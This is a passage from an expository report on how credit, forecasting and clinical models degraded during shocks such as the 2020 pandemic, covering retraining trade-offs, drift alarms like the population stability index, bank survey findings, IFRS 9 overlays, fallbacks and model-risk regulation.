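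The two models that let local risk vary over time overshot the most. These models carry part of one year's unexplained defaults into the next year's forecast. If the odds of default quadruple and half of that rise carries over on a log scale, the forecast odds for the following year are doubled. The models with constant local risk spread the unexplained defaults over two decades of data, so their forecasts changed less. One of the time-varying models still had the best average AUC of the five, but its forecasts of each year's total loss had a typical error of $496 million, compared with $382 million for the same model without the time component. Its estimate of how long local conditions last fell by more than half once 2021 was in the training data, which was too late to improve the 2021 forecast.

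In the spring of 2020, economic forecasters had to decide whether to keep data from the pandemic months, drop it or give it less weight. Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, studied this choice for vector autoregressions (VARs), which forecast several economic series at once from their recent values. US unemployment rose by 10 percentage points in April 2020, around a hundred times its usual monthly change. When Lenza and Primiceri treated the pandemic months as ordinary data, those three months out of more than thirty years were enough to make the model's forecasts unreasonable. Diebold (2020) relayed a similar finding on his blog. A VAR fitted to data up to the end of 2019 gave more stable forecasts than one refitted with the newest months.

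Lenza and Primiceri's own solution was to assume that the economy worked as before but that the shocks hitting it were much larger. Their model is

this month's values = forecast from past months + s × ordinary shock

with s equal to 1 before March 2020. They estimated s at about 17 for March, 70 for April and 20 for May. Dividing each month's data by its s makes the shocks comparable again, and it means that a squared error in April 2020 counts for 1/4,900 of one in an ordinary month.

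That is close to dropping the month, and the fitted weights were indeed very similar when they left the pandemic out. The difference is in the uncertainty. A model fitted without the pandemic gives a narrow range of forecasts, as if the next months will be calm. Lenza and Primiceri assumed that the excess in s would shrink by 20% a month. Starting from 20 in May 2020, this gives

s = 1 + 19 × 0.8¹² = 2.3

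a year later, so an ordinary shock in May 2021 would still be more than twice its usual size. The 20% was an assumption, because their data ended in May 2020. They first wrote that dropping the data "vastly underestimates uncertainty". In the journal version, Lenza and Primiceri (2022), in *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020*, wrote only that it "may underestimate uncertainty".

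This method works only if someone identifies the unusual months. Modelers can instead assume from the start that extreme shocks happen more often than a bell curve implies, so that the model automatically gives less weight to any extreme month.

Discounting the lockdown data in the same way would have left EDF's forecasts about 5% off for weeks, whereas a lender that had discounted the 2020 defaults would have predicted 2021 better. EDF had to forecast the next day, when the lockdown would still be in force, while the mortgage models had to forecast a whole year, by which time the spike had passed. Whether to discount unusual data therefore depends on whether the unusual conditions will outlast the period the forecast covers.

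Inflation was harder because the surge lasted long enough to be worth learning from and then reversed. A method that treated the high figures of 2021 as noise would have missed the rise, while one that learned from them quickly might have predicted high inflation for too long, as the model based only on past inflation did.

### When retraining pays for its cost

Retraining often takes little computing time. Kündig and Sigrist fitted their slowest model in about half an hour on a laptop. Testing and approving a new model takes much longer, as American Express found in 2020, and each new version can introduce a mistake.

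Suppose each retraining costs c, and each day that a model ages adds an amount h to the daily cost of its errors. A firm that retrains every T days pays an average of

c/T + hT/2

per day, which is lowest when T = √(2c/h). If c is $2,000 and h is $10, the best interval is 20 days. If conditions start to change a hundred times as fast, it is two days.

Label delay weakens the case for frequent retraining. When labels take d days to arrive, the newest training data are already d days old at retraining, which adds h × d to the daily cost however often the firm retrains. A lender with a two-year delay reduces the average age of its newest data from about 24.5 months to 24 by switching from monthly to daily retraining. A delivery company that learns outcomes within hours reduces it from about three and a half days to half a day by switching from weekly to daily. This may help explain why daily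 retraining did so much better than weekly retraining at Grubhub.

The formula assumes steady change. After a sudden jump, the decision depends on how long the new conditions last. Suppose a firm needs 14 days of new data, then pays $2,000 to retrain and saves $400 a day. The savings exceed the cost of retraining if the new conditions last more than 19 days. But when those conditions end, the retrained model will be wrong. If its errors cost $400 a day for a week, and retraining again costs another $2,000, the new conditions need to last more than 31 days. A firm that keeps the old model running in the background can switch back without retraining, which lowers the threshold to 26 days. A mixture makes the same switch gradually, without anyone having to decide. Some firms retrain when a drift alarm goes off, but they depend on the alarm being right.

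### The bias of testing on known crises

The best method in these replays depended on the shock. Daily updating worked for electricity, where demand stayed unusual for weeks and results came in every day. Economic figures helped with mortgages in the financial crisis because they moved before the defaults were known. They helped much less in the pandemic, when government relief weakened the link between unemployment and default. For a brief spike, it is better to give the data little weight and widen the range of forecasts. Researchers usually choose a method after the shock, but a firm has to choose before it knows which kind of shock it faces.

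Tan's work includes a rare measure of how misleading this can be. Home Credit, a consumer lender, ran a competition that scored models on how well and how steadily they ranked borrowers from week to week. Tan added three features that summarised borrowers' past payment problems and used no economic figures. On the later weeks of the data Tan had, the features seemed to halt a decline in how well the model ranked borrowers, although the estimate was very uncertain. On the competition's hidden weeks, which came later still, they reduced the score from 0.260 to 0.132 in one part of the test and from 0.209 to 0.044 in the other. A second version, trained with a different random seed, also did worse than the model without the features, by about half as much. Tan had tested on later data, as a fair replay requires, but the improvement didn't carry over to the following months.

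Writing down a test's design in advance gives some protection. Tan did this before running the Freddie Mac test, and the gain was smaller than in the original Fannie Mae test. But a design written in advance doesn't correct for how episodes are chosen. Researchers replay 2008 and 2020 because those shocks turned out to be large, and they rarely replay scares that did not develop into shocks. A method that reacts strongly to the first bad figures tends to look good in a replay of a large shock. The harm from its false alarms would show up only in periods such as Upstart's summer of 2025, when the warning signs soon faded.

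## Tests of monitoring: which alarms detect a failing model

A firm that can't know in advance which retraining method will suit the next shock can still try to notice quickly that its model has stopped working. It can monitor the model's inputs, its outputs, and its errors once outcomes are known. For a lender, these are the applicants' details, their scores, and the gap between predicted and actual defaults. The lender has the details and scores on the day of the application, but it can't tell whether the forecasts were right until it sees which borrowers default.

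### The population stability index

The most widely used check on inputs and scores in credit is the population stability index (PSI), according to du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. An analyst sorts applicants into bands and compares each band's share in the development data (expected) with its share now (actual):

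PSI = sum over bands of (actual − expected) × ln(actual / expected)

Suppose the bands each held 20% of applicants when the lender built its model, and applicants have since moved towards the higher scores.

| Score band | Expected | Actual | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |
| Second | 20% | 15% | 0.014 |
| Middle | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Fourth | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
| Highest | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
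| Total | | | 0.135 |

Du Pisanie and colleagues credit Lewis with the usual rule of thumb: an index below 0.1 indicates no substantial change, one from 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and one above 0.25 a substantial change. In the example, the index therefore indicates a small change, although the top band has grown by half.

The total would be the same if the actual shares were reversed, with 30% of applicants in the lowest band. An analyst has to look at the bands to see whether applicants seem safer or riskier, and even that can mislead. In the subprime boom, the average credit score of new borrowers rose while their default rate doubled.

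A more serious limitation is that the formula does not include outcomes. If every band keeps its 20% share but defaults triple within each one, the index is still zero. Any alarm that uses only the model's inputs and outputs has the same limitation, because the model gives the same applicants the same scores whatever happens to them afterwards. Such an alarm would have missed part of the rise in risk at a given FICO score during the financial crisis.

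Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a collections scorecard, a model that predicts which late payers will catch up. The scorecard can look stable while higher inflation or interest rates make it harder for those customers to pay, because the hardship takes time to appear in the recorded data. They also describe the opposite error, in which a new lender enters the market and checks everyone's credit file for marketing purposes. A model that counts recent credit checks then rates people as riskier although their finances haven't changed.

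Small samples also cause false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring with cases drawn at random from the same census data as the reference, so every alarm was false. The index exceeded the alarm threshold of 0.2 on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on about 12 days with 150 cases, on fewer than two days with 200, and on none with 300 or more.

Sampling noise alone gives an average index of roughly

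(number of bands − 1) / number of cases

Singh used ten bands, so 50 cases give a value of about 0.18 for a single input. The data had 14 inputs. A lender with 50 applicants a day could avoid most of these alarms by pooling a week or two of applications, but would then detect a real change later.

When samples are large, significance tests can flag trivial changes. Du Pisanie and colleagues compare 100,000 customers, of whom 50% are men, with a later 100,000, of whom 50.5% are men. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%, though no lender would care about the difference. The stability index for the same data is 0.0001, which indicates almost no change. Sample size also mattered a great deal when *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* tested alarms on X-rays from when COVID-19 emerged.

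### Late outcomes and hidden defaults

The full two-year result of a loan made in March 2020 wasn't known until March 2022, but the lender had some evidence much sooner. If the first payment was due in April, a borrower who never paid was 90 days behind by July. The lender could compare new loans with older ones at the same age. Suppose 0.3% of its earlier loans had defaulted after six months, and 0.9% of its March 2020 loans had defaulted by September. With 10,000 March loans, that is 90 defaults instead of the usual 30, far too many to be chance. With 500, it is four or five instead of one or two, and the lender can be much less sure that the increase is real.

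Payment holidays made this comparison unreliable in 2020. Under the CARES Act, the American relief law passed that March, a lender that let a borrower pause payments generally had to keep reporting the loan as up to date if it had been up to date before. So someone who had lost their job and was paying nothing could keep a clean credit record. Stimulus payments were also raising credit scores.

Payment holidays can mislead an alarm based on forecast errors, as an example with invented figures shows. A lender expects 30 of its 1,000 borrowers to default by a certain date. A hundred of them take payment holidays, and 15 of the other 900 default. The recorded default rate is 1.5%, half the forecast, so the model appears too pessimistic. If all 100 borrowers on payment holidays would otherwise have defaulted, the rate would have been 11.5%. The lender could count paused loans separately and treat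 their outcomes as unknown, which would give a range from 1.5% to 11.5%. That range is too wide to set prices with, but using it would stop the lender from lowering its forecasts.

Kündig and Sigrist's replay had the opposite problem, because it counted borrowers who were allowed to skip payments as defaulters. So before trusting an error alarm, a lender has to check whether a recorded default still means what it did in the training data.

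### Estimating accuracy without new outcomes

A firm that can't wait for new outcomes can estimate its model's current accuracy from old ones. Suppose the model was right for 90% of applicants with long credit histories and 70% of those with short ones. When 80% of applicants had long histories, its overall accuracy was 86%. If that share drops to 35%, the firm can reweight the old results to the new mix and estimate an accuracy of 77%. This method, called importance weighting, assumes that the model is still right as often as before within each group.

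In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested importance weighting on a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music subscription. They measured the model's performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high when a model catches most cancellations and raises few false warnings. When they raised the share of inactive users, the F1 estimate from importance weighting was off by 0.01 on average, compared with 0.12 from assuming no change. They then simulated a software fault that set the recorded activity of half the users to zero. This time importance weighting was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 from assuming no change, because it treated active users with broken records as if they had lost interest.

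Leest and colleagues' own method reproduces the known faults in old data with known outcomes, then reweights that data for the change in customers. When values were missing from the subscription data, its estimates of accuracy were off by 3.0 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for importance weighting and 13.5 for assuming no change. These figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers introduced the faults themselves and knew what to reproduce.

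They also point out that engineers rely on input drift as a warning even though it correlates only weakly with lost performance. In week 6 of their twelve-week demonstration, customer profiles were missing for a substantial share of users, but restoring them would hardly have helped. Correcting a mix-up in payment types would have helped more.

In week 8 the model's performance fell sharply, but the estimate didn't show it. The share of customers who cancelled had nearly doubled from the week before, and the fall would have occurred even without the simulated faults. Leest and colleagues don't establish the cause, but concept drift would produce this pattern. Outcomes took 37 days to arrive, so a firm that relied on the estimate would have kept trusting the model for more than a month.

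Another approach monitors how the model uses its inputs. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, calculate how much each input adds to or subtracts from each prediction. For a linear model with unrelated inputs, this is

contribution = weight × (value − average value)

One test measures how much each input contributes to the model's predictions, then trains a classifier to tell the contributions in the old data from those in the new data. If the classifier does no better than chance, the model is treating the new cases much like the old ones. A change in an input that the model ignores doesn't affect the contributions, so it can't set off a false alarm.

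The method can also detect changes in how inputs combine. A lender might have as many applicants with heavy debts as before, and as many with irregular incomes, but more with both. Mougan and colleagues simulated such a change with 50,000 cases in each period. Separate tests of the two inputs found no change, but the contributions had clearly changed.

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, a doctoral thesis (Mougan Navarro, 2025), develops the idea and reports that it is more sensitive than comparing the distributions alone. But the feature contributions depend only on the model and the inputs, so if the same kinds of people apply and three times as many default, neither this alarm nor the stability index will go off.

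### Finding the cause of a drop

Once some outcomes are known, a firm can investigate what kind of change caused its model's errors. Cai and colleagues do this by comparing the two periods on a shared population. Suppose 80% of a lender's old applicants had long credit histories and 40% of its new ones do. The model's error rate has risen from 5% to 10% for applicants with long histories and from 15% to 20% for those with short ones.

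1. Pool equal numbers of old and new applicants, and train a classifier to estimate from the recorded facts whether each one is new. Here it gives a chance of one third for a long history and three quarters for a short one.
2. Weight each old case by its chance of being new, and each new case by its chance of being old. Both samples now have the same mix, with 64% long histories.
3. Calculate the model's error on each weighted sample. It is 8.6% for the old cases and 13.6% for the new ones.
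4. Compare these with the unweighted errors, which are 7% for the old cases and 16% for the new ones.

The error has risen by 9 points, from 7% to 16%. Of that rise, 1.6 points come from a larger share of applicants who were always hard to predict, 5 points from concept drift, and 2.4 points from applicants who were rarer in the old data.

In the employment example, Cai and colleagues deliberately left education out of the model. People in Maryland tend to have more education than people in West Virginia, so people with the same recorded characteristics had different chances of having a job in the two states. The method correctly attributed a substantial part of the lost accuracy to concept drift. Adding education to the West Virginia data raised the model's accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%. An analyst who didn't know that education had been left out would have to guess which input was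 missing.

The method can't give the first warning, but it needs fewer new outcomes than a new model would, and a lender could apply it to early missed payments.

Wang's sequence of checks for a falling KS statistic uses the same kind of reweighting. In one simulation, a risky group grew from 35% to 75% of borrowers and KS fell from 51.3% to 21.5%. Reweighting the old borrowers to the new mix gave a KS of 20.7%, so the change in mix explained the whole fall. In another simulation, Wang weakened the model and left the inputs unchanged. KS fell from 74.6% to 27.3%, and reweighting made almost no difference.

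In that second simulation, the inputs had the same distribution in both periods, so the classifier should have had an AUC near 0.5, but it scored 0.644. Singh's experiment uses 0.6 as the alarm threshold for this kind of test, so Wang's classifier would have raised a false alarm for covariate shift.

### Sepsis alerts in the spring of 2020

Hospitals provide an unusually well measured case of a model's output changing during a sudden shock. The Epic Sepsis Model scores patients for their risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the score is high. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted these alerts from November 2019 to April 2020, with at most one per patient per day. They aligned each hospital's counts to the date of its first COVID-19 case.

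| Week | Patients per day | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The share of patients with an alert rose before the number of alerts did. The share stayed between 8.5% and 9.6% in the eight weeks before the first case and was 10.6% a week after it. By then the hospitals were emptying so fast that the number of alerts had fallen slightly, so a monitor that tracked only the number would have detected the change a week late.

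Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many of the healthier patients, but that can explain only part of the rise. If none of the patients who left had set off an alert, the original 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would have given a share of 14%, but the actual share was 21%. The remaining patients must have been setting off more alerts than before.

Wong and colleagues didn't measure whether the alerts were correct. COVID-19 patients were often severely ill, so the alerts may have correctly identified patients in danger. The model may also have misclassified a viral disease as the bacterial infections that hospitals' sepsis procedures mainly address. An output alarm can't distinguish between these possibilities, but nurses had extra work either way. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19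 hospitalisation, because nurses reported that there were too many.

### Speed against false alarms

Any alarm checked often enough will eventually go off by chance. A daily test at the 5% level gives about 18 false alarms a year. One remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of inputs tested. Singh writes that this greatly reduced false alarms but made real changes harder to detect. However, the paper's detailed results list the same number of false alarms with and without the correction, so they don't show how much it helped.

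Alarms based on errors have the same problem. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) compared eight of them on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after it. The table shows the results for five of the eight when the change was sudden.

| Alarm | False alarm before the change | Change detected | Average delay, in cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 99.1% | 27 |
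| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 96.2% | 77 |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 94.0% | 60 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 90.8% | 405 |
| Page–Hinkley | 99.6% | 0.4% | 1 |

Page–Hinkley looks fastest only because its average delay covers just the few streams in which it hadn't already given a false alarm. Three of the alarms not shown also gave a false alarm in more than 90% of streams. Farran left all the established methods on their default settings. Tuning would probably improve them, but many firms presumably use the defaults too.

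PITMonitor, Farran's own method, works like a gambler betting that the pattern of the model's errors has changed. It raises an alarm when the gambler's money has grown twentyfold. If the pattern is stable, the bets are fair, and the chance of the money ever growing that much, and so of a false alarm, is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. ADWIN has no such guarantee but did better in this test. When the change began in a small part of the data and spread, ADWIN needed 115 cases on average to detect it, and PITMonitor needed 1,919.

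Farran's alarms received every outcome immediately, which never happens in lending. A lender would gain far more from monitoring early missed payments than from switching to a better test.

A stricter alarm threshold reduces false alarms but delays real ones, which can leave a degraded model in use for longer. *KAISEN* (2026) tested a monitor that tracks whether a clinical risk model treats patients with Medicaid or no insurance differently from those with commercial insurance. The monitor detected 40 of 48 artificial changes, after about 3,000 patients on average, and raised 27 false alarms. In one group of patients, a stricter threshold eliminated the false alarms. The monitor missed changes in some groups and raised false alarms in others, but rarely did both in the same group, so a hospital can't rely on a threshold that worked elsewhere.

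For an American lender in the spring of 2020, the possible alarms would have come in roughly this order.

| What the lender monitors | Earliest sign of trouble | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants' details and scores | Within days | No reaction to pure concept drift |
| Requests for payment holidays | Late March or April | Many who asked could still pay |
| First missed payments | April or May | Payment holidays hid them |
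| Defaults on new loans | July | Few cases, and holidays hid them too |
| Complete two-year results | March 2022 | Too late to help |

Firms learned from the news that shops had closed, sooner than they could have from any of these alarms. They needed monitors to identify which of their models the closures had affected. A slower change, such as the decline in lenders' screening before 2007, is not announced, so firms depend much more on their error alarms to detect it.

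How many false alarms a firm can accept depends on what it does when an alarm sounds. Suppose it runs a weekly check with a 2% chance of a false alarm, and a real shock comes once in ten years. It will have about ten false alarms for every real one. These do little harm if an analyst spends an afternoon on each, but a lot if the firm stops lending for a week each time. The firm could act only after two alarms in a row, which would cut the false alarms it acts on to about one in fifty years if the weeks were independent. They usually aren't, because a holiday season or a broken data feed can distort several weeks together.

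In the sepsis data, an alarm set to go off after one week above the previous range would have done so about two weeks after the first case. An alarm that required two weeks above the range would have gone off about three weeks after the first case, around the time Michigan paused its alerts. The earlier alarm would have justified asking nurses and checking a sample of patients, but on its own it gave no reason to think the model was wrong. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, which covers 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals, reports that retraining a clinical model in response to drift alarms improved its performance during the pandemic. However, a hospital learns many of its outcomes within days or weeks, so it can check an update much sooner than a lender can.

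## Surveys and supervisory reviews: manual adjustments and other fallbacks

When monitoring flags a possible problem with a model, a bank often has too few outcomes to retrain it. The bank then needs a fallback, such as a manual correction, a simpler model, review by staff, tighter limits or a halt. Supervisors can ask many banks at once, including those that would never publicise a failure, how their models performed and which safeguards they have. But the banks assess themselves, and they rarely report how large an error was or how much money a safeguard saved.

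### The Bank of England's survey of August 2020

In August 2020 the Bank of England asked banks how the pandemic had affected their use of machine learning. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reports that around 35% saw a negative effect on their models' performance. *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (Bank of England, 2021) says the results cover 17 UK banks and nine foreign banks operating in the UK, which together account for about 88% of UK bank assets. Six insurers also answered, but the Bank left them out because they were too few to represent their industry.

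The 35% represents nine of the 26 banks. Each bank counts equally, so those nine could hold most of the group's assets or only a small share. Banks could call an effect large or small but gave no error rates, so a fraud model that raised a few more false alarms and a credit model that missed half of all defaults could both count towards the 35%. Bholat and colleagues acknowledge that the answers don't show how much the affected models mattered to the banks' finances.

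The survey was probably too early to catch some failures. By August a bank could tell whether its fraud model was blocking too many purchases, but it couldn't know whether the loans it had made in March would default within two years, and many borrowers were allowed to pause their mortgage payments. Some of the banks that reported no harm may not have seen it yet.

Bholat and colleagues think that rising unemployment and the payment holidays were the likely cause, and that banks had to recalibrate their traditional models too. The results don't compare the two kinds of model, so they aren't evidence that machine learning was more fragile.

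Half of the same banks said machine learning had become more important to their future operations, and none said it had become less important. Much of the new interest was in tasks such as answering customers' enquiries and processing applications for government-guaranteed loans. About a third of the banks had more applications running than before the pandemic, but only 16% had given existing ones more money or staff, and a similar share had given them less. Some banks were probably maintaining more models with the same number of people.

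### What later surveys found about monitoring and back-ups

The Bank has also run four surveys jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). In the first, before the pandemic, more than 60% of firms had alert systems and a "human in the loop", according to McKee, Whittaker and Carty (2019). Some also had back-up systems or kill switches. According to the consultancy AlixPartners, an alert system flags unusual behaviour for an employee to investigate, a human in the loop reviews or approves a decision before it takes effect, and a back-up system does the same job as the model, or a similar one, and can replace it if it fails.

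Seventy-one firms answered the 2022 survey. AlixPartners reports that 42% used some form of monitoring to manage machine learning risks, but they gave no details of the safeguards on particular applications. The Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2022) gives a much higher figure from its questions about firms' most advanced and most critical applications, where 81% monitored outcomes against a benchmark or checked data quality. The gap suggests that the reported rate of monitoring depends heavily on how the question is asked. Neither figure shows how often firms checked, or how bad a result had to be before they acted.

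In 63% of those applications, firms compared the outcomes with those of a model that didn't use machine learning. This is useful in a shock because a bank that already runs a second model has a possible back-up and some record of how well it works.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that gradient boosting made up 32% of the AI applications that 118 firms reported, more than any other type of model. Ordinary gradient boosting models can't follow a trend beyond the range of their training data. Among firms using AI, 88% tracked accuracy or similar measures, and 72% tracked robustness and stability. But the latest complete accuracy figure for a credit model may describe loans made two years earlier. Nearly half of firms (46%) said they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because other companies had supplied it.

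The fourth survey came out in October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 94% of the 105 firms that completed the survey in full had company-wide AI policies or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and around half reported periodic reviews. Suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms considered highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. A bank that buys its model may be unable to refit it quickly, and would then have to correct the model's output or switch to something else. Earlier that month, Wraight's *Data Quality for AI Governance* (2026) described an FCA paper that had found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring.

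The firms and the questions changed between surveys, so 60%, 42% and "around half" don't show a trend. The figures suggest that many firms have an AI policy but no routine for checking whether each model still works.

### How a bank adds an overlay

Under the accounting standard IFRS 9, a bank records the losses it expects on its loans before the borrowers default. For a group of similar loans, a simple version of the calculation is

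expected loss = amount lent × chance of default × share lost in a default

An overlay is a manual correction to a model's output, in this case an amount that staff add to the expected loss because they think the model has missed something. British supervisors call it a post-model adjustment.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank has lent £10 billion, its model gives every borrower a 2% chance of default, and the bank loses 40% of the balance when someone defaults. The model's expected loss is £80 million. Borrowers who owe £1 billion of the total are on payment holidays, and the model treats them as up to date. The bank's credit staff think that 10% of them will default. The overlay is then

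£1 billion × (10% − 2%) × 40% = £32 million

and the bank records an expected loss of £112 million. Its profit for the year falls by £32 million.

Staff have to revise the overlay whenever the model's estimates change. If a new unemployment forecast raises the model's chance of default to 3% for everyone, the model covers part of the risk that staff had added by hand. The gap for borrowers on payment holidays shrinks from 8 percentage points to 7, and the overlay should fall from £32 million to £28 million. Otherwise, the bank would count £4 million twice.

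This kind of overlay makes the bank recognise losses earlier, so that it is less likely to pay shareholders money it will need later. It doesn't prevent any losses, and if the bank corrects its accounts but leaves its scoring model alone, it will go on making the same loans at the same interest rates.

### Whether judgement improved on the models

Suppose 4% of the borrowers on payment holidays default and the model's forecast for everyone else is correct. Losses are then £88 million, and the bank can release £24 million of its £32 million overlay, which adds to its profit. The staff were right that the model's forecast was too low, but adding the overlay made the forecast less accurate, changing an £8 million underestimate into a £24 million overestimate.

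In general, a positive overlay brings the forecast closer to the truth only if

actual loss > modelled loss + half the overlay

which is £96 million in this example. Put another way, the bank has to end up needing more than half of what it added. The share of an overlay that a bank later releases would therefore be a simple test of judgement against the model, if a release always meant that the feared losses hadn't happened. However, a bank can also release an overlay because the borrowers have repaid early, because it has sold the loans, or because a new version of the model now includes the risk. An analyst would need to separate these reasons before using the released share as a score.

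Even then, the pandemic would be close to a single test. Government support held down defaults at many banks at once, so if twenty banks had all set aside too much, their errors would not be independent evidence of bad judgement. Setting aside too little is also the more serious error, because it may leave a bank short of capital in a recession, whereas setting aside too much lowers reported profit for a year or two. Staff could reasonably choose an overlay that they expected to release in part, although that would reflect caution rather than a better forecast.

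Evidence from other industries is mixed. Planners' overrides made Amazon's warehouse forecasts very slightly worse, but entering the lockdown date by hand improved the electricity forecasts in the French replay. Judgement seems most likely to help when people know a specific fact that the model lacks, such as the date payment holidays end, and much less likely to help when they only have a general feeling that times are uncertain.

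The same distinction affects whether a reviewer can test an overlay. If staff write that the model treats borrowers on payment holidays as up to date, a reviewer can check the claim, repeat the calculation and ask how many of those borrowers have since resumed paying. An overlay justified only by economic uncertainty gives the reviewer nothing to test and could stay in the accounts for years. Managers could also add a vague overlay in a good year and release it in a bad one to make profits look steady. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends comparing results with actual outcomes when a model relies heavily on expert judgement. A bank could check its overlays the same way by recording the forecast with and without each one.

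### Other fallbacks, and what they cost

To lose less, a bank has to change its decisions, and raising the cut-off is the fallback with the clearest numerical evidence. According to VantageScore's figures, a lender could have halved its default rate from 1.6% to 0.8% by raising its cut-off from 750 to 810. This shows that the approach works for new loans when the model still ranks borrowers correctly. It would not help with a model like the airline's, whose ranking had become no better than chance.

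A stricter cut-off can reduce defaults and still lower profit. Suppose that 10,000 applicants score above 750 and 6,000 of them score above 810. The lower cut-off leads to 160 defaults and the higher one to 48. Raising the cut-off therefore avoids 112 defaults, but it also turns away 3,888 people who would have repaid. If the lender loses $5,000 on each default and earns $200 on each repaid loan, it avoids $560,000 in losses but gives up about $778,000 in profit. The stricter cut-off raises profit only if the lender earns less than about $144 on each repaid loan.

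The evidence for falling back on a simpler model is weaker. Kiefer and Mayock's results support it, since logistic regression usually forecast mortgage defaults in other years better than a random forest did. But the model that missed three quarters of the defaults on 2006 subprime loans was also a logistic regression, which a bank would probably use as its back-up. In the French electricity replay, forecasts that used only recent demand were even worse than the failing model's in the first month of lockdown. A back-up helps only if its errors come from a different source, and a bank can't assume this when it has fitted both models to the same years.

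Staff can review doubtful cases, but a shock creates many at once. A bank that receives 5,000 applications a day and refers 4% of them needs ten reviewers if each can handle 20 a day. If a shock raises the share to 20%, the bank needs 50 reviewers. If it still has only ten, applicants wait or reviewers spend a fifth of the usual time on each file. In 2020 banks also had to deal with what Bholat and colleagues call an unprecedented increase in customer enquiries, so spare staff were probably scarce. American Express manually overrode its old fraud model but published no error rates, so its experience doesn't show whether review reduces losses.

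AI agents that take many actions an hour would make the shortage worse. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in a speech reported in Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* that having a person approve everything an agent does would probably be unworkable. So far, British firms have mostly limited what their agents can do on their own. In the 2026 survey, 2% had agents with broad autonomy, and no more than 9% had, or expected to have within a year, agents that carried out trades, started payments or approved outcomes for customers.

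A limit on volume works even when nobody knows what is wrong with the model. If a bank halves its lending and the average loan is as bad as before, it halves its losses. But the bank also gives up half the profit if the model turns out to be sound, so a limit makes most sense for new models and for the first weeks after an alarm. American Express limited volume in this way when it gradually released its rebuilt fraud model, but nothing went badly wrong, so the release doesn't show how much the limit would have reduced losses.

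The last resort is to suspend the model. *Response to the Treasury Committee call for evidence on AI* (2025), by the trade body UK Finance, lists kill switches among the controls on automated trading, along with pre-trade checks, human oversight and annual validation. A kill switch can stop a faulty program from sending more orders, but the firm still owns whatever the program has already bought. Zillow similarly still had thousands of homes to sell after it closed its buying service. The reconstruction of August 2007 showed that selling everything can be worse than waiting, and Medallion's managers came close to overriding their models shortly before prices recovered.

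A company can stop using a model and keep operating. Under Bounce Back Loans, a British scheme for small firms in 2020, lenders didn't assess whether applicants were creditworthy, and the government guaranteed the whole of each loan. Firms got money quickly, without waiting for banks to repair their credit models, but the guarantee passed the losses to taxpayers. By December 2020, Bholat and colleagues were reporting that banks might expect more defaults on some of these loans than on others, and that some banks were using machine learning to find the riskiest.

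Of these fallbacks, only the higher cut-off is supported by loan records showing a lower default rate. The case for volume limits rests on arithmetic, and the evidence on back-up models, staff review and suspension is mixed and comes from a few replays and individual cases. A bank could get better evidence by leaving a small random share of decisions to the old model during a fallback and comparing the results. This would cost money if the model was failing, but it would show when the bank could safely switch back.

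### What the rules require

In Britain, the main text is Supervisory Statement 1/23, which the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's supervisory arm, published in 2023 and which took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Its five principles cover identifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and dealing with models that perform badly. Under the fifth, banks should have procedures for post-model adjustments, have someone independent review the adjustments, and be ready to restrict a model's use. The statement therefore treats fallbacks as a routine part of running a model, but it leaves each bank to decide which fallback to use and when.

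The principles apply to any technology, and the PRA planned to refine them during 2026, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). At meetings with the Bank of England (2026), several firms called the statement pragmatic, and most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. Firms have an interest in saying so because detailed rules would restrict them more.

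On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced the best-known American text, SR 11-7 of April 2011, with SR 26-2. They expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. SR 26-2 describes ongoing monitoring as checking whether a model still performs as expected when products, customers or market conditions change. A model that doesn't "may warrant overlays, adjustment, or redevelopment", depending on the bank's own policy. The regulators set no threshold for action, no deadline and no compulsory fallback.

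They also state that a bank won't face supervisory criticism merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law that result from poor model management. So an American bank without a tested fallback isn't breaking a rule, but it could face supervisory action if the lack of one contributes to serious losses.

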